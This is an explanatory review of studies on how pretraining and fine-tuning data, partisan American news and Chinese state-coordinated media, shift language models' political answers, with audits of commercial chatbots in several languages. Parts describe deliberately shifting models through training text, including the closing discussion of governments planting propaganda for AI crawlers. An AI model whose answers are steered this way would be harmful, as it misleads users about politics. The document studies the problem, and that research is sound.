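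Little of this text looks like news. One common topic in the fine-tuning data has the keywords "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful", and another has "request", "assistant" and "respectful". Neither is among the main political topics in Dolma3. Some of the documents labelled left may therefore be replies to offensive requests. If a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group and the assistant declines with a paragraph about respect and diversity, the classifier could count the conversation as left-leaning. The model would still learn from that conversation, but the source would be a developer's rules on harmful content.

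The preference data are harder to interpret, because each example contains a better and a worse answer. For each pair, the usual method, direct preference optimisation, reduces

−log σ(*β*(*g* − *b*))

where *g* is the rise in the log-probability of the better answer since this stage of training began, *b* is the same for the worse answer, *β* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between *g* and *b* matters. If both answers to a question about climate policy lean left and the better one is merely clearer, the pair teaches clarity and gives the model little reason to move left. If the better answer is neutral and the worse one leans left, the pair pushes the model away from the left. An audit would have to label the better and worse answers separately to show which way the data push.

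Other studies of Olmo models show that post-training can add biases. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training stages of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference stayed flat from the base model through fine-tuning, then jumped during preference training. The related Olmo 3 32B Think went through the same stages without the jump. Its preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's compared chat replies. This suggests that the content of the preference data caused the jump, although this bias isn't political.

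*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that pretraining and later training contributed more evenly to bias in Olmo 3 7B. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the total proportion of bias, to 35.8 percent, and two later stages raised it to 46.2 and then 51.5 percent. Pretraining set much of what the study calls deep bias, which later training hardly changed. The study did not measure bias on a left-right scale, so political lean may follow a different pattern.

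Small amounts of political text can also shift a finished model. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 moved right on four political tests after being fine-tuned on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning text, and that a version fine-tuned on left-leaning text moved left. Olmo 3's main pretraining run used about 870,000 times as many tokens. The experiment shows that the number of tokens is a poor guide to their influence, although it used concentrated political material, while the political examples in an ordinary post-training dataset are scattered.

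If pretraining accounts for a fraction *q* of the finished model's lean, and news accounts for a fraction *w* of pretraining's contribution, then news in the pretraining corpus accounts for *qw* of the lean. For example, if *q* is one half and *w* is one fifth, the share of the surplus that came from large news sites in Dolmino, news would account for a tenth of the model's lean. Both values are guesses about influence, and *w* could be much higher if a model learns more from a newspaper article than from a blog post. News could also affect the model indirectly through post-training, if it shaped the lean of the people or models that wrote the example answers.

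Researchers could estimate *q* by post-training the same Olmo 3 base model twice, once on the original data and once on a version without the political conversations. If the second model leaned just as far left and answered just as consistently, those conversations would have contributed little. If its lean mostly disappeared, the news in the pretraining corpus could explain only a small part of the original model's politics.

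## Further pretraining on left-wing and right-wing news

Researchers can test whether partisan news changes a model's answers by training copies of one model on text from different political sides and comparing the results. Feng and colleagues did this in 2023 with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They knew of no earlier work that traced media bias from training text to a model and then to the tasks people use it for.

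### The news collection

Feng and colleagues took their news from BIGNEWS, a collection of 3,689,229 articles on American politics. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, built it from pages that 11 outlets published between January 2000 and June 2021. They labelled the outlets left, centre or right using AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. Almost half the articles came from left-leaning outlets, so they also made a balanced version with nearly equal numbers from each side. The table's word counts are calculated from their figures.

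| Label | Outlets | Articles in the balanced version | Average length | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Daily Kos, HuffPost, CNN, *Washington Post*, *New York Times* | 779,499 | 714 words | 557 million |
| Centre | *USA Today*, Associated Press, The Hill | 772,194 | 538 words | 415 million |
| Right | *Washington Times*, Fox News, Breitbart | 779,859 | 619 words | 482 million |

To stop a model from learning to recognise publishers instead of politics, Liu and colleagues hid each outlet's name in its own articles and removed opening and closing paragraphs that contained stock sentences, such as a columnist's job description. They also used a classifier to drop pages that weren't about politics. The classifier was right about 88 percent of the time, so some non-political pages, such as recipes and match reports, probably remain.

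The left and right corpora are more alike than their labels suggest because of how the articles were collected. Every article gets its outlet's label, even if the article is neutral. Liu and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each outlet, so the same news agency report could appear in both corpora.

### Six corpora and twelve new models

Feng and colleagues divided the BIGNEWS articles into left, centre and right corpora. They made three more corpora from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They then used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, partly to avoid creating hateful models. They trained a separate copy of RoBERTa and of GPT-2 on each corpus, which gave them 12 new models, and gave each copy the political compass test before and after this training.

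This was strictly further pretraining, because neither model was trained on example answers to political questions. Training could make up to 20 passes through a corpus.

Feng and colleagues describe the six corpora as similar in size, so they probably used the balanced version of BIGNEWS. The corpora have similar numbers of documents, but the news corpora hold at least ten times as much text as the Reddit ones. The left-wing Reddit corpus has 796,939 posts averaging 44.5 tokens, or about 35 million tokens, while the left-wing news corpus has about 557 million words. Even if the program cut off long articles at RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens, the news corpora would hold several times as much text.

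### How far the scores moved

The left-wing corpora generally moved the models towards the left and libertarian ends of the compass, and the right-wing corpora moved them towards the right and authoritarian ends. Feng and colleagues give the average changes for RoBERTa, on scales from −10 to +10.

| Score | Average change after news | Average change after Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.64 | 1.60 |
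| Economic | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The largest change they report came from further training RoBERTa on left-wing Reddit data, which moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. They call most of the other shifts relatively small, and suggest that further training cannot easily alter a model's existing lean.

The news effects are small under the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues recovered. The 0.90-point economic change is less than the average effect of completely reversing one answer, and the 0.64-point social change is equivalent to reversing one or two of the 43 social answers. The six-point change from left-wing Reddit is equivalent to reversing about 13 social answers.

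The published averages also don't fit the six-point change. If the three Reddit corpora moved the social score by an average of 1.60 points, ignoring direction, the three changes would add up to 4.8 points, which is less than the 6-point change from left-wing Reddit alone. Feng and colleagues may have averaged the changes with their signs, so that movements to the left and right partly cancelled out. In that case, the 0.64 average for news could also reflect larger movements in opposite directions.

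Feng and colleagues suggest that news affects economic answers more because newspapers often report on the economy, while political arguments on social media tend to be about culture and identity. This is plausible, but the large social change could also come from the wording of the test. RoBERTa had to fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement". Reddit users presumably write "I agree" and "I disagree" much more often than reporters do, so training on Reddit posts could change the word RoBERTa predicts there without changing its politics. The test counts it as authoritarian to agree that a one-party state avoids arguments that delay progress, or that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. If agreement counts as authoritarian for most of the social statements, a model that simply switched from "agree" to "disagree" would appear to have become much more libertarian. Also testing reversed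 versions of the statements would have separated the two explanations.

Chance is harder to rule out for the small news effects than for the large Reddit one. Feng and colleagues do not report how much the compass scores vary when they repeat the further pretraining on the same corpus. A consistent direction across many models would be better evidence than the size of any one shift. If each of the eight partisan models were equally likely to move either way on a scale, independently of the others, all eight would move in the expected direction in one of 256 experiments on average, and six or more would do so in about one of seven. The paper's statement that models "generally" moved in the expected direction could describe either result.

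### More text, more passes and later news

Feng and colleagues tested whether more partisan text would cause larger shifts in RoBERTa by increasing the size of the corpus and the number of passes through it. The economic score stayed near the centre. The social score changed somewhat but did not keep moving towards either extreme.

They treat this as mildly reassuring, because it means that nobody can make an extremely partisan model just by training longer. It also weakens the evidence that the lean of the sources affects the model, since the effect did not grow with more training. But a real effect could level off, because once a model has learned which words usually follow "tax cut" in conservative newspapers, a tenth pass through the same articles will teach it little.

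Feng and colleagues also split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration. In most cases, training on the later text left the model further from the centre than training on the earlier text. Some right-wing corpora were exceptions. RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on the later right-wing Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 showed a similar pattern with right-wing news. Feng and colleagues speculate that the models picked up an anti-establishment view of economics that had spread on the right.

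They interpret the general pattern as a sign that the models absorbed growing polarisation. But the amount of text and the subjects in the news also changed between the two periods. The later left-wing Reddit corpus has 558,125 posts, more than twice the 237,525 in the earlier one, and the later period included a new president and then a pandemic. To isolate the effect of polarisation, researchers would need equal amounts of text from both periods on the same subjects.

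### Hate-speech and misinformation detectors

Feng and colleagues then trained the original RoBERTa and its four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. On misinformation, the original had a balanced accuracy of 88.8 percent, the left-news version 88.6 percent and the right-news version 86.5 percent. Left-trained detectors were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning media, and right-trained detectors did the reverse. On hate speech, the two news versions differed by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy, but the gaps varied with the target. The left-news version scored higher on hate speech about Black people (89.9 against 88.8), and the right-news version scored higher on hate speech about Christians (89.6 against 87.8). The left-news version found slightly less of the hate speech about Black people (84.7 percent against 85.3),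 but more of its detections were correct (82.4 percent against 79.2). The right-news version found much more of the hate speech about Christians (81.7 percent against 74.1) with almost the same rate of false alarms. These results do not depend on the compass test, so they are separate evidence that the partisan corpora changed the model. However, Feng and colleagues did not build detectors from the centre versions, so some of the difference from the original RoBERTa may come from further training in general.

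### What the centre corpus controls for

The centre corpus lets researchers subtract the general effect of further training on news. In an invented example, a model starts with a social score of 3.0 and scores 2.4 after training on centre news, 1.6 after left-wing news and 2.9 after right-wing news. Compared with the centre version, left-wing news lowered the score by 0.8 points and right-wing news raised it by 0.5. A comparison with the starting score would include the 0.6-point drop that came with centre news, so left-wing news would seem to have lowered the score by 1.4 points and right-wing news by only 0.1.

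Feng and colleagues plot the centre models on a chart, but they measure average changes from the original model, so the averages include whatever effect news has in general.

The centre corpus is also an imperfect match. It comes from three outlets, one of which is a news agency, and its articles are on average about a quarter shorter than those in the left corpus. The mismatch is worse for Reddit, because the centre posts come from forums that don't discuss politics. Comparing left-wing Reddit with centre Reddit therefore can't separate the effect of left-wing views from the effect of training on political text at all. Comparing the left version of a model with the right version avoids this problem, since both were trained on political text.

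Even in that comparison, the sources differ in topic and style. Haider and colleagues found that Breitbart covered immigration much more than CNN did. If a model trained on Breitbart changes its answers about immigration, it may have learned from the slant of the articles or from how many there were. Someone auditing a corpus can count both as effects of the source. A developer who wants to correct the lean needs to know which one caused it, because correcting for slant requires different articles about immigration, while correcting for quantity requires fewer.

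### Matching articles by story

Liu and colleagues had already built a tool that could separate slant from topic. They grouped articles from different outlets that covered the same event, using the score

0.4 × (similarity of the wording) + 0.6 × (overlap in the people, places and organisations named)

For each article, the program looked at what every other outlet published within three days and took the best match if its score was at least 0.23. This produced 1,060,512 groups with an average of 4.29 articles. Liu and colleagues tested the program on articles that people had already matched, giving 1 point if it ranked a correct article first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The average was 0.68 on articles from AllSides.

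A researcher could train one model on the left-wing article from each group and another on the right-wing article. The two training sets would then contain roughly equal amounts of text about each event and differ only in how the events were covered. Feng and colleagues did not use the groups this way, but the experiment on Chinese state news in the next section does match topics.

Liu and colleagues used the groups for a different purpose, which was to train a version of RoBERTa called POLITICS that would be better at recognising political lean. RoBERTa represents each article as a long list of numbers, which works like a position in space. The training program takes an article *a*, an article *p* about the same event from the same political side, and an article *n* about that event from the opposite side. It then reduces

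max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + 0.5)

where *d* is the distance between two articles. If *p* is 1.0 away and *n* is 1.2 away, the value is 0.3, so the program moves *p* closer and *n* further off. It stops once *n* is at least 0.5 further away than *p*. A second objective pushes apart articles from the same outlet about different events, so that the model cannot rely on house style. The training also includes ordinary hidden-word prediction, with extra weight on names and emotional words.

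POLITICS scored an average of 68.6 out of 100 on six tests of recognising political lean, compared with 64.3 for the original RoBERTa. A version trained only to fill in randomly hidden words in the same balanced news collection scored 64.6. Training on more than two million political articles therefore barely improved this ability until Liu and colleagues added an objective that rewarded it. This doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues' findings, because recognising a lean is different from having one and the training articles came from the left, centre and right.

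Liu and colleagues balanced the number of left, centre and right articles in training, but their models still predicted words better in centre and right articles than in left ones when tested on 30,000 articles kept out of training. They suggest this is because Republicans have become more alike in their language than Democrats. The mix of outlets may also explain it, because the left corpus combines five outlets, from Daily Kos to the *New York Times*, while the others combine only three each.

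### Training at the end compared with a mixed corpus

Feng and colleagues added one-sided news in a single block after the model's original training. This probably exaggerates the effect compared with including the same news in an ordinary mixed corpus, because no other text follows to counteract it.

A hypothetical example shows how large the exaggeration might be. Suppose left-leaning outlets follow the phrase "the senator's tax cut was" with "reckless" 60 percent of the time, right-leaning outlets do so 20 percent of the time, and a model learns whatever proportion is in its training data. Training only on left-wing news would bring the model to 60 percent, and training only on right-wing news would bring it to 20 percent, a gap of 40 points. In RefinedWeb, about 86 percent of the documents from rated outlets came from the left, and training on that mix alone would give 54 percent. But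 if rated outlets supply only a tenth of the phrase's occurrences, and other websites use "reckless" 40 percent of the time, the model would learn 41.4 percent. An even mix of left and right outlets would have given 40 percent, so the imbalance in the news changes the prediction by 1.4 points.

Late training could also understate the effect of news. Feng and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the original training, which they say had already fixed much of the model's lean. If so, news included throughout the original training might have more influence than the same news added afterwards. Nobody can convert their 0.64 or 0.90 points into an estimate for an ordinary corpus without knowing which of these errors is larger.

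A researcher could bring the experiment by Feng and colleagues closer to ordinary training, at little expense, by mixing the partisan news with general web text. For example, they could train separate models on text containing 1, 10 and 100 percent left-wing news, then do the same with right-wing and centre news. If the effect disappeared at 1 percent, the original experiment would be weak evidence about models trained on ordinary web text.

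### Other models trained on partisan text

Several other groups have trained models on text from one outlet or party, usually to study the people who wrote or read it. They often call this fine-tuning, but it counts as further pretraining here because the model still learns only by predicting words.

Guo, Ma and Vosoughi (2022), in *Measuring Media Bias via Masked Language Modeling*, used further pretraining to measure bias in news outlets. According to *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023), they trained a separate copy of BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, on articles from each of ten American outlets. Each copy then filled in hidden words on five polarised topics, and they treated the difference between two copies' predictions as the distance between the two outlets. They report that this captured the outlets' bias reliably, and that models trained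 on one topic worked almost as well on others. The method depends on each copy absorbing something particular to its outlet, which supports the idea that word prediction transfers slant. But it measures the distance between outlets and doesn't give a model a left-right score.

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) compared such models with real audiences. They trained copies of BERT on one week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or NPR, and turned questions from national surveys into sentences with a blank. One sentence was about whether requiring most businesses to close was "necessary" to address the outbreak. The original BERT gave that word a probability of 0.188. Chu and colleagues calculated a score by dividing the trained model's probability by the original's, so a drop to 0.141 after training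 on one outlet would give a score of 0.75. They also added up the probabilities of synonyms such as "required".

After further training on a week of news, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of each outlet's audience that chose the answer, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training. The correlation fell to 0.19 when synonyms were not counted.

This correlation pools questions as well as outlets. If most Americans thought closures were necessary and most news coverage implied that they were, all four models could predict that answer correctly without reflecting any difference between Fox viewers and *New York Times* readers. A more specific check is whether the model trained on Fox News predicts Fox viewers' answers better than those of *New York Times* readers.

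In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues used tweets instead of news, training one copy of GPT-2 on posts by Republicans and another on posts by Democrats. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) reports that each party's data contained 4.7 million tweets, or 100 million words. When the researchers asked the models to continue "Fauci is a", about the government scientist Anthony Fauci, the Democratic model's most probable word was "hero", at 10.4 percent. The Republican model's top three were "liar" at 3.0 percent, "joke" at 2.7 percent and "hero" at 2.1 percent.

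The two models also ranked 16 public figures very differently, each rating the other party's politicians poorly. These clear effects came from text alone, but Twitter users state their opinions of politicians far more directly than most news reporters do. Attitudes to a named person may also be easier to shift than positions on taxes or welfare.

### Training on example answers

A developer can also give a model a political lean by training it on example answers to political questions. Most of the evidence on newer chat models comes from this kind of training, so it is less useful for judging the effect of news in a pretraining corpus.

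*The Political Preferences of LLMs* describes the best-known case, in which a small amount of fine-tuning moved GPT-3.5 left or right. The left-wing training text included articles from publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and the right-wing text included articles from *National Review* and *The American Conservative*. Publications were classified as left or right by their AllSides ratings. Both sets also contained book excerpts and synthetic answers that GPT-3.5 had written from a left-leaning or right-leaning point of view in response to political questions.

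The synthetic answers make it impossible to tell how much the articles contributed. A model trained on conservative answers to political questions will probably give conservative answers on a political test, even if its training included no conservative journalism. The right-wing set was about one-seventieth the size of the right-wing part of the balanced BIGNEWS collection, but it still moved the model into right-leaning regions on several tests, although the study shows the shifts only on charts. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison with RoBERTa, but the contrast suggests that a few example answers can shift a model's political lean more than a large number of articles can.

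The same study included a third version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on a think tank's writing about reducing polarisation and on matching synthetic answers. It ended up nearer the centre than the other two. This is a partial control, showing that fine-tuning did not push the model to one side regardless of content. It doesn't separate the effect of the articles from that of the synthetic answers, because all three versions were trained on both.

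The more recent fine-tuning experiments in *From Data to Model in Bias* and by Kamal and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether political content matters, and neither was designed to compare left-wing with right-wing American news.

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that repeats Feng and colleagues' design on a large, recent model. The version of RoBERTa they used has about 125 million parameters, and Olmo 3 32B has roughly 250 times as many. Without such an experiment, it is unclear whether larger models learn an outlet's slant more accurately or are better at keeping the outlet's views separate from their default answers.

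## State-controlled news as a test case

Chinese state news is a useful test case because the government scripts or selects some of the text, so there is little doubt about whose side it takes. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text from a training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. In one of their six studies, they further pretrained a model about 100 times the size of the RoBERTa that Feng and colleagues trained on partisan American news.

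The researchers call news that the Chinese state scripts or curates "state-coordinated media". For scripted news, the state provides the wording and outlets publish it. The researchers used unscripted news from state-controlled outlets as a comparison. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for a general audience, they say that none of the studies could prove their claim alone and that the argument rests on all of them together.

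### State text in a Chinese corpus

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, for wording that also appears in state-coordinated news. It compared runs of five consecutive words, so it could find edited copies as well as exact ones. If a website reprints a 12-word sentence but changes the sixth word, three of the sentence's eight runs still match. However, a long official title can also fill a five-word run, so a match on one run would be weak evidence of copying.

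More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 percent. State-coordinated text was about 41 times as common as text from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which Good Authority describes as a more independent source on Chinese politics.

Overall, 1.64 percent of documents shared wording with state-coordinated news, but among those that named political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name. A model learns what usually follows a leader's name from documents that contain that name, so the higher figures matter more for its political answers.

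### Copies outside news sites

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

A count by web address would find only about 370,000 of the 3.1 million documents and put the state's share of the Chinese corpus at 0.2 percent instead of 1.64 percent. A longer list of official websites would not fix this undercount, because most copies of the state's wording are on other sites. According to Lantern's summary of *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), a search of Common Crawl found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media domains, so the crawler reaches nearly all the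 official sites.

The same problem could distort a comparison of left-leaning and right-leaning news. Let *hₗ* be the proportion of left-leaning outlets' text in a corpus that appears on their own domains, and *hᵣ* the same proportion for right-leaning outlets. If a domain count gives a left-to-right ratio of *M*, the ratio including copies on other sites is

*M* × *hᵣ* / *hₗ*

The domain count for RefinedWeb gives a ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text of 6.1. If half of the left-leaning text and a quarter of the right-leaning text were on the outlets' own sites, the ratio for all the text would be 6.1 × 0.25 / 0.5, or about 3. If the two proportions were equal, the domain count would miss a lot of text but still give the correct ratio.

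The 12 percent figure does not apply directly to American news, because the Chinese state wants other outlets to repeat its text, while many American publishers try to prevent unlicensed copying. Still, the finding is a good reason to search a corpus for the wording of American articles as well as for the web addresses of the outlets that published them.

### Testing what commercial models have memorised

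AI companies could have removed state-coordinated text before training their models. Waight and colleagues could not inspect the companies' data, so in their second study they tested whether commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state media.

They chose 2,000 phrases, half from state-coordinated media and half from general Chinese web text, using a statistical method called LASSO. It fits a formula that predicts from the phrases in a document whether the document comes from state media. The method minimises

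prediction error + *λ* Σ |*βⱼ*|

where *βⱼ* is the weight given to phrase *j* and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty reduces most of the weights to exactly zero, which leaves the phrases that best distinguish the two kinds of text.

The researchers gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked whether it produced the second half almost exactly. The models were GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the 1,000 state-media phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the general web phrases.

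This is reasonable evidence that the companies did not filter out all such text. It does not show which source a model learned a phrase from, because a state slogan may appear in a government newspaper, a private blog or an article criticising the government. Official language can also be so formulaic that a model might guess an ending that was not in its training data. A model that can complete a slogan does not necessarily favour the government when answering questions, so the researchers needed an experiment to test whether it does.

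### Training Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text

The third study used Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023 for anyone to download. The researchers trained separate copies further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news matched to it by topic and date, or on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They tested the copies at ten points, from 100 to 1,000 steps of training.

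At each point, GPT-4o compared a copy's answer to each question with a baseline's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The questions concerned China's leaders, institutions and politics. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a companion page to the article, the baseline was Llama 2 with instruction fine-tuning, a form of post-training, but no further pretraining. The score is the proportion of questions on which GPT-4o chose the copy's answer, so 0.5 is chance level.

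After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. In an example reported by Good Authority, the model was asked whether China is an autocracy. Before the training, it answered that China was, with power concentrated in the central government. Afterwards, it answered that China was a democratic country and its socialist system was a form of democracy.

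The score counts how often an answer became more favourable and ignores by how much. If 80 of 100 answers became slightly more favourable and the other 20 slightly less, the score would be 0.80. It would also be 0.80 if those 80 answers changed from criticism to praise. The answer about autocracy reversed completely, but one example cannot show how common reversals were. The score is also on a different scale from the political compass, so it cannot show how many times larger this effect is than the ones Feng and colleagues found.

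### What the matched news rules out

The three training corpora let the researchers separate explanations that a simple before-and-after comparison would combine.

| The model trained on scripted news compared with | Explanations the comparison largely removes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without further pretraining | None | More Chinese text, news style, subject matter, period, scripting |
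| Llama 2 trained on general Chinese web text | Further training in general, more Chinese text | News style, subject matter, period, scripting |
| Llama 2 trained on matched state-controlled news | Those above, plus news style, subject matter and period | Scripting, including the repeated use of set phrases |

The web-text comparison also helps check whether GPT-4o, the judge, mistook fluent, formal Chinese for praise. A model trained on more Chinese may write it more fluently, but training on general web text should improve the model's Chinese too, so fluency alone would be unlikely to give the scripted-news model a higher score.

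The matched news separates the effect of how a story is written from the effect of which story is chosen, which the partisan American experiments did not do. Suppose the Chinese state scripts an article about a new railway, and a state-controlled newspaper publishes its own report on the railway that week, in the same language. If training on the scripted article makes a model more favourable to the government than training on the newspaper's own report does, the choice of subject cannot be the reason.

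Princeton SPIA reports that training on scripted news produced more pro-government answers than training on other Chinese text. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of whole outlets that the way news is written affects a model.

The matched comparison probably understates the full effect of state control, though. The state also controls the newspapers that published the comparison articles, and their unscripted reports may praise the government too. Matching by topic also removes the effect of story selection, so if the state keeps a scandal out of every newspaper, neither training set will mention it. The comparison measures the additional effect of scripting news that the state already controls.

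### Effects in other languages

The training text was in Chinese, but the model's answers also became more favourable when the researchers asked questions in other languages. The effect was largest in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese. Waight and colleagues attribute this to shared tokens. Japanese, for instance, uses many Chinese characters, so a model can process parts of both languages as the same tokens. What it learns about a token in Chinese can then affect its predictions in Japanese.

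The effect was weaker in English than in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from Chinese state media in the same way, they should therefore give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The researchers could test this prediction without seeing any company's training data.

### Asking commercial models in Chinese and English

The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in both languages, and Fortune (2026) reports the results for four models. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. This share was higher for the more capable model from each company.

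Nine people also compared answers in a blinded test and judged the Chinese one more favourable 75.3 percent of the time, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgement.

Questions that researchers write may not resemble what people normally ask. In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues therefore used real users' questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and from Chinese question-and-answer websites. They report that the pattern held for these questions and extended to prompts about Russia and North Korea.

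These audits support the researchers' explanation, but other explanations are possible. A difference between answers in two languages does not show which answer is slanted. If English-language news is unusually critical of China, that could explain part of the gap. State control could also affect the answers through censorship, even without scripted news, because a model trained on Chinese text would rarely see criticism that the authorities had deleted.

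The model's answer may also depend on what the language suggests about the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers shifted towards the asker's apparent politics, and a question in Chinese probably comes from a Chinese speaker. Translation can also introduce differences, since the usual Chinese word for "propaganda" is less negative than the English one and can also mean "publicity". Finally, a company may have given its model fewer post-training examples in Chinese than in English, which would leave its Chinese answers closer to what it learned in pretraining.

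### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, researchers looked for the same pattern outside China, using 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. They chose countries with a dominant language of their own. Spanish would be a poor choice for this test because newspapers in many countries publish in it, and no single government controls them all.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about each country's government in the local language and in English. In countries with less media freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In countries with the freest media, the language made little difference, and the local-language answers were sometimes slightly less favourable.

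Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational. Countries with little press freedom may differ from others in ways that also affect a model. For instance, some of their languages have much less text on the web, so a model's training data may include less about local politics and its answers may default to official descriptions. The researchers focused on China to examine the steps between media control and a model's answers.

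### The same tests on newer models

The article spent almost a year and a half in peer review, and by the time it appeared, the companies had essentially retired the models it covered. The researchers therefore repeated their audits on newer models and published the results on a companion website.

The pattern across countries remained. In 38 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its language, local-language answers tended to favour the government more, compared with English ones, where the press was less free (correlation −0.89). The 95 percent confidence interval is −0.94 to −0.80 if the countries are independent, but neighbouring countries often have similar histories and media laws, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Good Authority shows the pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

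Every newer model also gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was strongly favourable to the government in both languages. A test that measures only the difference between languages would miss most of that, because a model that gives equally favourable answers in both would score zero.

To compare the models directly, the researchers kept the language constant and had a language model judge pairs of answers from nine models. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players. It gives each model *i* a strength *sᵢ*, and the probability that its answer is judged more favourable than model *j*'s is

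exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*sᵢ*) + exp(*sⱼ*))

Two models of equal strength would each win half of their comparisons, and a model with a strength advantage of 1 would win about 73 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages. Its training data might explain this, but so might its developer's post-training choices or the rules that Chinese companies have to follow.

The newer models completed far more of the memorised phrases than the older ones, but the tests differed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion website, the researchers let the ten newer models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the originals. They also changed the instructions because some models, particularly Gemini, otherwise commented on a phrase in English instead of continuing it. These changes could explain part of the increase, and newer models may also memorise more of everything.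 Comparing state phrases with general web phrases within each model is safer, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the general ones.

### How much applies to ordinary news outlets

Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before the experiment, which probably made its Chinese answers easier to change. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model learns what proportion of documents about a leader are favourable. If it is trained on 5,000 of these documents in Chinese, 40 percent of them favourable, and then on 6,400 more, 95 percent of them favourable, the proportion rises to 71 percent. If it had started with 500,000 documents, the same additional training would raise the proportion only to 40.7 percent. A current model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about American taxes and immigration, so a few thousand partisan articles might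 have much less effect on its answers on those topics.

The researchers caution in Good Authority that recently added documents are more likely to influence a model, which also limits the experiment by Feng and colleagues. However, CulturaX contains nearly 500 times as many matching documents as the researchers used. Their experiment therefore shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it doesn't estimate how much the state text in a full corpus changes them.

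State direction is also a stronger influence than an American outlet's usual lean. The Chinese share of 1.64 percent is not much higher than the 1.34 percent of RefinedWeb that came from left-leaning American outlets, although the first figure counts matching wording and the second counts web addresses. But a government can have many outlets print the same favourable sentence about a leader and can remove criticism from the rest. American outlets write most of their political coverage separately, most of their articles are neutral, and a corpus that contains the *New York Times* usually also contains Fox News. Training on American news therefore exposes a model to competing descriptions of the same politician, which should weaken the effect of any one outlet.

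The researchers have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, but they think the incentive will grow as more people use the models. Graf and colleagues (2026) have studied a related problem, computational propaganda in pretraining data. If governments begin to write text specifically for AI crawlers, they could publish it on sites that look unrelated to any news organisation, and outlet ratings would give developers little help in finding it.
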